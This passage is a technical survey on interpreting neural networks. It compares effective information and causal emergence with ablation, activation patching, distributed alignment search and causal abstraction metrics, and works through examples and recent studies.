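Much about how EI would rank neurons, features and circuits follows from the definitions, without experiments. A trained layer is usually deterministic, so its determinism is already 1 and coarse-graining cannot raise it. Coarse-graining can then increase effectiveness only by lowering degeneracy, in the theory's original sense, which it does by merging states that have the same effects.

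Suppose the input to a single ReLU takes one of eight values, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally often. All four negative inputs produce 0, and each positive input produces itself. EI is 2 bits out of a possible 3. Merging the negative inputs into one state leaves five states with five different effects, which raises EI to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and the CP score from 0.67 to 1. The theory correctly favors ignoring how far below zero the input is, since that doesn't affect the output. But anyone who knows what a ReLU does would already ignore it, and doing so reveals nothing about what the neuron represents.

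The two versions of the theory can give very different scores to individual features. EI cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, so an on/off feature such as "the model is going to refuse" can score at most 1 bit. If a layer transmits 1,000 bits under equal weighting, a description needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to have a higher EI, so the single feature would always score lower than the neurons. CP is not limited by the number of states. If the feature's state in one layer completely determines its state in the next, its CP is 1, the highest possible value. EI therefore penalizes the short descriptions that researchers usually want, while CP can give a perfect score to a description that ignores nearly everything the layer does.

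### Directions and neurons get the same score

The most direct alternative to describing a layer by its neurons is to describe it by an equal number of directions. If this change of variables is invertible, it only relabels the layer's states. Relabeling reorders the rows and columns of the transition matrix, so EI, CP, determinism and degeneracy stay the same.

For example, suppose two on/off neurons, *a* and *b*, swap values from one layer to the next. Each of the four joint states has a different successor, so EI is 2 bits. An analyst could instead describe each layer with *u*, which equals *a*, and *v*, which records whether *a* and *b* differ. Their four joint states also have different successors, so EI is again 2 bits.

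The neurons are nevertheless a better description of this mechanism. The new value of *a* depends only on *b*, and the new value of *b* depends only on *a*. In the other description, *v* stays the same, but *u* flips if *v* is "yes" and stays the same if *v* is "no". Knowing only *u* or only *v* therefore gives no information about the new value of *u*. The connections between single neurons account for all 2 bits, while the connections between single new variables account for only 1.

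This example points to a basic mismatch between the theory and the debate about neurons and features. Much of that debate is about how to divide a layer's state into separate variables, but EI and CP score whole states, so they cannot detect the division. Yang and colleagues can detect it by drawing a graph of the EI between individual variables, with special edges for effects that need several variables together. An analyst could use this graph to look for the description with the fewest joint effects, but that would be a different criterion from choosing the level with the highest EI.

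For continuous activations, describing a layer by its neurons or by directions gives the same effective information only if the analyst sets the layer to the same activation vectors in both cases. Setting two neurons independently to values between −1 and 1 covers a square of activation vectors, while doing the same with two diagonal directions covers a square rotated by 45 degrees. The scores can then differ, but only because the analyst tested different activations.

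### When a sparse autoencoder is a coarse-graining

The theory requires a macroscale to have fewer states than the microscale, not fewer variables. An SAE can meet this requirement even though its dictionary is larger than the layer. The encoder assigns exactly one list of feature values to each activation vector, so the number of lists that occur cannot exceed the number of activation vectors, and it is smaller if the encoder assigns the same list to different vectors.

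A standard encoder merges states whenever fewer features are active than the layer has neurons. If 50 features are active in a layer of 512 neurons, their values fix at most 50 of the activation vector's 512 dimensions. The vector can then move slightly in at least 462 independent directions without changing any feature value, provided that no inactive feature is right at its threshold. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a type of SAE that guarantees this merging by keeping only a fixed number of the largest features and setting the rest to zero.

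Merging is harmless if the lost directions don't affect the next layer's output. They are then like the negative inputs to a ReLU, and merging reduces degeneracy without reducing determinism. If they do affect the output, setting the features is an ambiguous intervention because it doesn't fix the lost directions. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by keeping the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra variable. The features and the error together determine the activations exactly, but this description only relabels the layer, so its EI is the same as that of the neurons.

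Zhang and Liu's Neural Information Squeezer makes the same distinction explicit by splitting every coarse-graining into an invertible change of variables and a second step that discards some of the new variables. They tested the method on a spring, with two noisy readings each of its position and velocity. The errors in each pair were opposite, so adding the two readings cancelled the noise, and the score peaked at two variables, the correct number. A deterministic layer has no noise to cancel, so any gain from discarding variables must come from discarding those that have no separate effect on the next layer.

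Researchers often simplify features further by treating each one as on or off. This merges many more states, and EI can help choose the cutoff. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and switches on a feature in the next layer whenever it exceeds 0.8. If an analyst counts it as "on" above 0.5, setting it to a random "on" value activates the next feature only 40% of the time, and EI is 0.24 bits. Moving the cutoff to 0.8 raises EI to 1 bit, because "on" and "off" now each have one certain effect. EI is highest at the cutoff where the next layer responds, which may not be the cutoff at which the feature looks most meaningful to a human reader.

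Another difficulty with a large dictionary is that most combinations of features may be impossible. Suppose 4,096 features each switch on when a weighted sum of 512 activations exceeds a threshold. By a standard geometric bound, the activations can produce fewer than 2²²²⁷ of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ conceivable on/off patterns. The theory defines a coarse intervention as an average over the fine-grained states that realise it, so an intervention that sets an impossible pattern is undefined. An analyst who randomises the features independently would almost always choose a pattern that the layer cannot produce.

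### Circuits and the parts they leave out

The theory's broader definition of a macroscale covers circuits, but for simplicity Hoel used only coarse-grainings in the examples for Causal Emergence 2.0. To score a circuit, researchers must decide what the omitted components do, and this decision can determine the result.

Suppose a neuron *C* switches on only if *A* and *B* are both on. Setting the four combinations of *A* and *B* equally often gives an EI of 0.81 bits. A circuit that contains only *A* and *C* can have at least three different scores:

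| Treatment of *B* | EI from *A* to *C*, in bits |
|---|---|
| Held on | 1 |
| Switched on or off at random | 0.31 |
| Held off | 0 |

With *B* held on, the smaller circuit has a higher EI than the complete description, so it counts as causally emergent, but it is correct only for inputs on which *B* is on. With *B* held off, the circuit appears to do nothing. None of these treatments is wrong in itself, and holding *B* on would suit a study of a task on which *B* is always on. But the theory has no rule for choosing between them, and a circuit's EI means little unless the researcher also reports the background.

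Another difficulty is that a circuit explains a particular behaviour, whereas EI usually measures effects on the whole next state. An analyst could count only the behaviour as the effect, such as whether a model answers "is" or "are". Yang and colleagues' method allows something similar, since it can coarse-grain causes and effects differently. But a choice between "is" and "are" has only two states, so EI cannot exceed 1 bit for any circuit, and several circuits may tie at that value.

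CP would break the tie unhelpfully, because it divides by the logarithm of the number of states and so penalises every extra component. A circuit of 200 on/off neurons that fully determines the answer could score at most 1/200 = 0.005. A variable with two states, "the neurons are set so that the answer will be 'is'" and "the neurons are set so that the answer will be 'are'", would score 1. That variable is a valid coarse-graining of the neurons, but it only restates the behaviour that the circuit was supposed to explain.

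### Three features in two neurons

A small case of superposition shows how these problems combine. Suppose three independent features each appear on 1% of inputs, and a layer stores them in two neurons. The layer represents each feature as a unit vector, with the three vectors 120 degrees apart. The activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features present.

The three directions add up to zero, so the layer has the same activations when all three features are present as when none is. The eight combinations of features therefore produce only seven different activation vectors. The neurons do not fully determine the input features, so the features are not, strictly speaking, a macroscale of the neurons.

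The next layer has three on/off detectors, one per feature. Each detector measures how far the activation vector points in its feature's direction and switches on if that value is above a threshold. If one feature is present, its detector measures 1 and the other two measure −0.5. If two are present, their detectors each measure 0.5 and the third measures −1. If all three or none are present, every detector measures 0.

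The next layer's detectors could use a strict threshold of 0.75 or a lenient threshold of 0.25. Both versions are correct when one feature is present. When two are present, the lenient detectors are still correct, but the strict ones miss both features. When all three are present, both versions miss all of them.

This difference hardly matters in the data, because two or more features appear together with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 times in 10,000. But when the experimenter sets all eight combinations equally often, as the theory's much-disputed convention requires, two or more features are present half of the time. EI therefore depends heavily on cases that almost never occur in the data.

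| How often each state occurs | Maximum, in bits | Strict layer | Lenient layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight feature combinations equally often | 3 | 1.55 | 2.75 |
| All seven activation vectors equally often | 2.81 | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Feature combinations as in the data | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.242 |

The strict layer appears to lose about half of the information about the features when the eight combinations are weighted equally, but it loses less than 2% when they are weighted by their frequency in the data. The weighting also changes the effect of a single feature. When feature 1 is present, its detector switches on only if the other two features are absent, which happens in a quarter of cases under equal weighting and 98% of cases in the data.

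The best level of description also changes. In the lenient layer, all seven activation vectors have different effects. The neurons already have the highest possible EI of 2.81 bits and a CP of 1, so no coarser description can improve on either score. The strict layer has only four possible effects, because either no detector switches on or exactly one of the three does. Merging the activation vectors that have the same effect leaves four states and raises EI from 1.66 to 2 bits and CP from 0.59 to 1. Under both versions of the theory, the best description is therefore the neurons for the lenient layer and a single four-valued variable for the strict one, although the two layers behave differently on only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

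An interpretability researcher would probably say that the layer stores three separate features, which differs from both recommendations. For the strict layer, that description is right on more than 99.9% of inputs. It scores poorly because equal weighting makes interference between features common, whereas superposition works only because such interference is rare.

Experimenters who set the two neurons directly would also have to choose a range of values. In the strict layer, setting them uniformly at random to points within 0.5 of the origin never switches on a detector, so EI is 0 bits. Extending the distance to 1, just far enough to include the activations that occur in the data, gives 1.10 bits. At very large distances, EI approaches log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, but nearly all of the interventions then set activations that no input produces.

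## The interventions used in interpretability experiments

Researchers who study language models usually run the model on a sample of inputs and overwrite one part of it. This avoids weighting every internal state equally, which Aaronson objected to, but the choice of what to write in still creates an intervention distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

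### What to write in place of an activation

Removing a component's contribution is known as ablation. A transformer has no value that means "nothing here", so every ablation has to write something.

| Intervention | Internal states it creates | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: write zero | One fixed value, which may never occur naturally | The model needs the component to write something other than zero |
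| Mean ablation: write the average over a reference set of inputs | One fixed value among the natural ones, which may not itself occur | The component's variation between inputs matters |
| Resample ablation or activation patching: copy the value from another input | Natural values for the component, in possibly new combinations with the rest of the network | Some of the difference between the two inputs passes through the component |
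| Optimal ablation: write the constant that does the least harm | One fixed value chosen by optimisation | Even the best constant is worse than the component |
| Feature editing: change the activation along one direction | The original activation in every other direction, possibly unnatural as a whole | Changing this direction is enough to change the output |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Suppose a component always writes 5 and later layers rely on that. Zero ablation breaks the model, while mean and resample ablation write 5 again and change nothing. The component is necessary but carries no information about the input. The mean can be as unnatural as zero. If a component writes +1 or −1 at random and later layers use only the square, its mean is 0, so mean ablation breaks the model. Resample ablation does no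 harm, and neither does optimal ablation, which would choose 1 or −1.

The direction in which researchers copy activations between two runs also matters. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for interpreting reward models, which score a language model's answers. It treats copying activations from a worse answer's run into a better one's as a test of whether a component is necessary, and copying the other way as a test of whether it is sufficient.

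Ablation and patching can disagree even in a simple model. Suppose component *X* writes +3 when the right answer is "is" and −3 when it is "are", component *Y* writes +2 or −2 in the same cases, and the sign of the total determines the answer. On an "is" input, ablating *X* by setting it to zero leaves +2, so the answer stays the same. Patching in *X*'s value from an "are" input gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the answer flips. *X* therefore looks dispensable under ablation but decisive under patching. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither kind of result bounds the other.

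*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares ablations by how far each moves a signal, relative to the difference between two paired inputs from opposite classes. In the example, zero and mean ablation move *X* half of that distance and patching moves it the whole way. Only patching flips the answer, because the flip happens at five sixths of the distance. The paper adds that later components often adjust after an ablation, which can hide part of the ablated component's importance.

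### How much the replacement value changes results

The choice of replacement value seems to matter less in tests that remove a proposed circuit than in tests that keep only the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the effect of removing a set of components differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. This makes sense because a test that keeps only a small circuit replaces most of the network's activations.

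A good score on such a test may not identify the right components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads in a Llama model and set the others to zero. On several languages, keeping a comparison group of heads preserved accuracy better than keeping any other selection, including the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison group did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that setting heads to zero can help a model by removing interference.

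Two papers had already reported this sensitivity in 2024. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something away, and the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. The circuit scored lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and its score under mean ablation rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. *Circuit Compositions* found that zero and mean ablation agreed closely for circuits that edit two strings, but not for those that edit one.

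Some findings hold across different interventions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked groups of components in GPT-2 Small by their role in recalling facts, and the same group came first under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation, although the size of the effects changed. A claim that one component matters most is therefore safer than a claim about the percentage of a behaviour that a circuit explains.

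### The dispute over patching one direction

Patching a whole layer can't show which feature in it matters, so researchers also patch single directions. They replace the activation's component along one direction with the component from another run and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which patching produces the desired output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Now suppose someone patches the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, using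 a run with input *x*′. The hidden values become

((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. The patch succeeds completely without changing unit 3, which normally does all the work. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the inputs, and unit 2 passes it on.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and compared the result with the residual stream at the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

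| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches lead to the same conclusion about the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP layer reverses the conclusion about that layer, because it slightly strengthens the right answer.

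In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations often vary in directions that the next weights map to zero, so a good direction can fail the test too. When they removed the part of unit 3's direction that has no effect on the output in the three-unit network, only 20% of the effect remained, although unit 3 is the real pathway.

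That 20% depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as patching along a one-dimensional subspace requires, it has the full effect. What remains of the supposedly illusory direction also has the full effect when rescaled, because the network has a single output, which depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of unit 3.

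Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, while their own direction in the residual stream flipped about 70%. They regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely flips an answer, but that three components of this strength together would. Wu and colleagues also criticised a related experiment on factual recall for training each direction on a single pair of facts.

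The two sides largely agree about what the patch does. The learned direction is reasonable evidence that someone can influence the answer from this layer, but the −8% is strong evidence against the claim that the layer normally supplies the model with information about which name came first. The remaining possibility is that the layer contains two pathways that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider implausible as a general explanation.

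*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

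Suppose the activations of two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, as in Makelov and colleagues' case, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching the direction with the largest effect still changes the output by 0.5.

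Training that always rewards a larger effect will find these directions. On a movie-review task in six small models, a standard version of DAS changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as patching the entire final state. Training DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, with no other changes to the method, removed most of the excess. At some locations in the networks, standard DAS produced an effect where patching the whole state had no significant one, so whether a layer appears to matter can depend on the training objective.

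### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study the more general problem of interventions that push activations outside their natural distribution. They prove that patching individual coordinates will sometimes push activations outside for almost any shape of distribution. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. Patching the top point's vertical coordinate into the rightmost point gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids the problem.

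Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. SAE reconstruction causes this shift even before anyone edits a feature. They stress that the shift doesn't by itself make a result wrong, and they did not show that it would change any published conclusion.

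They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a variable, an unusual value with the right sign doesn't undermine a claim about the output. A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway or changes how the network would behave in another context. Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim, because a change that never reaches the output can still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

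They illustrate the pernicious kind with a small network that has two natural activations for class A and two for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to either class B activation makes the network output A. In one case, this output depends entirely on a unit that is inactive in all four natural activations. In a larger version of the network, the same patched activation produces a third output, C, once a context variable exceeds 0.75. Natural activations produce C only when that variable exceeds 1.25, so testing only low values would miss the change.

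They suggest checking this by moving the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This removes the false success, but it would also remove the success in the other case, which used a unit that class A normally uses. Both patched activations move to the midpoint between the two class A activations, which no input produces and the network doesn't classify as A. Averages of natural activations are not necessarily natural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

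As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. In a synthetic task, using this objective alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of patches still gave the predicted answer. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with better performance on unfamiliar classes. But the method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to distinguish them.

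### Hidden pathways with known answers

Scoring a detector of pernicious divergence requires knowing which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this possible by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models answer as before, but some interventions activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which successes depended on them.

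Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". They scored each detector by how often it ranks a success through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. Distance from the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Successes through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. This is a problem for tools that check only the patched activation, such as Nadaf's library, which flags patches by Mahalanobis distance, a measure that adjusts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, that measure scored between 0.28 and 0.82.

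Their own detector forces later neurons to stay within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of activations raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.48, no better than chance.

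DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was 7% or less. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task in GPT-2 from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

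These experiments show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often one exists. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and DAS relied on later neurons leaving their natural ranges. The exception was when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally use. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this restricted DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious, while full patches at the same place produced no such cases. The results are reassuring about standard interventions, but only for pathways that the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used a detectable pathway and at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within its range.

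### Deleting single-token features

With an SAE, an experimenter can delete one feature from an activation and leave the rest unchanged. If the feature has value *f* and dictionary direction *w*, the experimenter replaces the activation *a* with *a* − *fw*. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this with features that respond to a single word and its variants. Deleting such a feature should lower the model's score for that word more than deleting a random feature of similar strength. This happened in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of SAE.

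In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in late layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers. In Gemma-3-1B, they lowered it 3 to 4 times as much. In both models, though, early deletions disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late deletions did. An experimenter who measured only the final score would therefore conclude that early features hardly matter.

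The type of SAE also affected the result, even on the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, it was significant in nearly every layer with either type.

Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with a third family, LlamaScope. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting LlamaScope features significantly lowered the word's score in 31 of 32 layers. But for 98% of the features, the word's rank among the model's possible next words, as read from the same layer, stayed within about twice its previous value. The features therefore look necessary when judged by score, but largely redundant when judged by rank. With GemmaScope, the rank stayed within that limit for only 62–71% of features in the two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested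 LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two families only on Gemma models, so differences between the models could also explain the result.

The experiments only set features to zero. Mean ablation would probably give similar results, because a single-token feature is off for almost all inputs and its average is close to zero. Resampling from random inputs would also usually set the feature to zero. A harder test would replace one word's feature with another's and check whether the model then behaves as if it had read the other word. Deletion can show that a feature contributes to the score for "Paris", but not that the rest of the computation uses that feature to distinguish "Paris" from "Rome".

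## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a level is valid

Effective information (EI) and the CP score measure how strongly the states at one level affect each other. Causal abstraction instead compares the network with a high-level model, a simple program with named variables. A researcher writes this model and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each variable. The model is valid if intervening on it always gives the same result as the matching intervention on the network. It does not need to score higher than the network on any measure.

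### The map between levels

Work on neural networks usually starts from the definitions in Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2019. The researcher specifies:

1. a high-level model, with a rule for calculating each variable from the others
2. a separate set of neurons for each high-level variable, with any remaining neurons treated as irrelevant
3. a value map for each variable, which turns the activations of its neurons into a value.

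The sets of neurons and the value maps together form τ, a map from states of the network to states of the high-level model. The two models are consistent if

τ(network after do(*a*)) = high-level model after do(τ(*a*))

for every input and every setting *a* of the neurons that belong to one or more variables. Textbook diagrams show this as a rectangle, with the network along the bottom, the high-level model along the top, and τ pointing up both sides. One route runs the network and then translates the result. The other translates the intervention and then runs the high-level model. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same state.

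A variable fails this test if interventions on it are ambiguous. The variable "all three are on" has a high CP score but fails for this reason in the network whose neurons follow neurons 1 and 2.

The condition resembles dynamical consistency, but it applies to individual variables as well as whole states. A researcher can therefore test whether a particular quantity corresponds to a distinct part of the network, which EI and CP cannot detect.

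Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that any map of this kind combines three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables and merging values. Circuits leave out variables, and treating a feature as on or off merges values. Features raise a further problem, because two directions can involve the same neurons and so cannot each have a separate set. The paper solves this by allowing interventions that modify an activation instead of replacing it. To set the feature along a direction *w* of length 1 to the value *v*, the experimenter changes the activation vector *h* to

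*h* + (*v* − *w*·*h*)*w*

which leaves every perpendicular direction alone. With this extension, one definition covers neurons, features and circuits.

### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first calculates *x* + *y* at some location *L* and then adds *z*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activations at *L*, and pastes them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This procedure, usually called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output.

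| What *L* passes on | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| None of the digits | 6 |
| One digit | 9 |
| The sum of two digits | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but it would also appear if *L* held *x* + *z* or *y* + *z*. Using (2, 6, 9) as the source would distinguish these possibilities, because the output would be 11 for *x* + *y*, 13 for *x* + *z* and 16 for *y* + *z*. The full test covers every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs when each input has three digits. It also checks that digits with the same sum produce activations at *L* that have the same effect on the output. For example, this must hold for all ten ordered pairs of digits that add up to 9.

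*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same comparison in a real model, a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it compares five high-level models: one in which no numbers have been added yet, one for each pair in which only that pair has been added, and one in which all three have been added.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

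Real networks rarely match a high-level model every time, so researchers report how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. For one high-level variable and one location in the network, the procedure is:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the high-level model on the source and record the variable's value.
3. Run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to that value. Its output is the prediction.
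4. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the chosen location.
5. Run the network on the base with the saved activations pasted in, and check whether the output matches the prediction.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

If the variable might be encoded along directions rather than in individual neurons, the researcher first applies a reversible map φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then applies the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains φ so that the network's outputs match the high-level model's predictions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead trains the network to match a chosen high-level model.

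An IIA score means little without a baseline. In the addition example, a location that has no effect would still score 6.7%, because *x* + *y* is sometimes the same for both inputs. In a task with two equally common answers, such a location could score 50%.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied interchange interventions to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A version of the language model BERT judged 88% of sentence pairs correctly, and its internal states partly matched the step-by-step logic used to generate the correct answers. A simpler network judged only 46% correctly, and its internal states showed no such match.

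### A benchmark with known explanations

Checking whether these tests work requires systems for which the right explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built ten:

- a gas of interacting particles
- a population of predators and prey
- heat flow in one dimension and in two
- a magnet
- a gene network
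- a logic circuit and a transistor circuit
- the MOS 6502 processor
- a small transformer that ranks numbers.

For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and several broken ones, such as an adding circuit with the wrong type of logic gate. They then tested more than thirty metrics on these explanations. Some metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, some compare how outputs respond to input changes, some measure what the internal states encode, and some compare the effects of interventions. Only the intervention metrics reliably separated correct explanations from broken ones. Several information-theoretic scores showed large errors even for correct explanations.

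The benchmark did not include EI among its metrics, and its paper cites the 2013 paper on causal emergence only in the introduction. EI would have been hard to include because it describes one model instead of comparing two. In the benchmark's gene network, a signal in one cell switches on a gene in neighbouring cells. A reversed rule, in which the signal switches the gene off, has the same EI as the correct rule, 1 bit. Hoel's theory avoids this problem by calculating the coarse rule from the system, so it does not need to test a proposed rule. The benchmark supports causal abstraction over statistical comparisons, but it does not directly test causal emergence.

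Méloux and colleagues also introduced a metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version draws a random intervention on the high-level model, picks a random low-level setting that realises it, runs both models, and translates the low-level result with τ. CAE is the average distance between the two results. Unlike IIA, it can compare internal variables as well as outputs. In some runs, it also overwrites the variables that the explanation leaves out, which changes nothing if they are irrelevant.

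The paper compares the metrics on six deliberately subtle failures. The table shows which failures were detected by IIA, by CAE without the test of omitted variables, and by the full CAE.

| Failure | Real system | Wrong explanation | IIA | CAE without omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | A resource affects the final number of prey | Leaves out the resource | No | No | Yes |
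| Backup path | *y* is on if *m* is on, or if *a* and *b* differ | Leaves out *a* and *b* | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong intermediate value | *m* = 2*x*, *z* = *m* + 3 | *m* = 3*x*, *z* = 2*m*/3 + 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious mediator | *x* affects *m* and *y* separately | *x* affects *y* through *m* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachable values | *m* is only ever 0 or 2, and *y* is on if *m* ≥ 2 | *y* is on if *m* ≥ 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
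| Wrong direction | *x* affects *y* through *m* | *x* affects *m* and *y* separately | No | Yes | Yes |

The backup path shows why the omitted variables matter. As long as *a* and *b* are equal, *y* copies *m*, and no intervention on *m* reveals anything wrong. If an experimenter sets *m*, *a* and *b* at random, then in a quarter of runs the explanation predicts "off" but *y* is on. Claims about circuits in language models carry the same risk, because they treat everything outside the circuit as irrelevant.

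However, randomising the omitted variables can also activate a pathway that no real input uses. If *a* and *b* never differ in practice, the explanation gives the right answer on every real input. Whether to reject it depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the network's normal behaviour or everything it could do. In the experiment with unreachable values, the test of omitted variables also sometimes pushed the system into states that made the correct explanation look worse.

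IIA's poor results in the table are only partly due to the metric itself. The "wrong intermediate value" is arguably just a change of units, since a value map that multiplied *m* by 1.5 would make the explanation exactly right. CAE rejects the explanation because the benchmark fixes the map in advance. Two other results are the reverse of what IIA's definition suggests. IIA missed the wrong direction, which swapping *m* should expose. It caught the unreachable values, which swapping should not expose, because swaps copy only values that occur and both thresholds agree on those. Implementation details may explain these two results.

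The evidence for CAE is strongest for simple systems. At most two of the ten systems leave out any variables, so the case for testing omitted variables rests mainly on the confounder and the backup path. None of the ten is a trained neural network. The transformer's explanation is known because a compiler produced its weights from a ranking program.

### How many interventions the test needs

For most systems in the benchmark, 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation almost every time. The gas needed more interventions because its measurements were noisier.

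The number of interventions needed to detect an error depends mainly on how rare the error is. Méloux and colleagues tested this with ranking transformers of different sizes and an explanation that was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. In a list of ten numbers, that happens a tenth of the time. The number of interventions needed was about 2.5 times the length of the list. If an error affects 1% of interventions, 30 random tests would miss it about three times in four, and a 95% chance of detecting it at least once would require about 300 tests.

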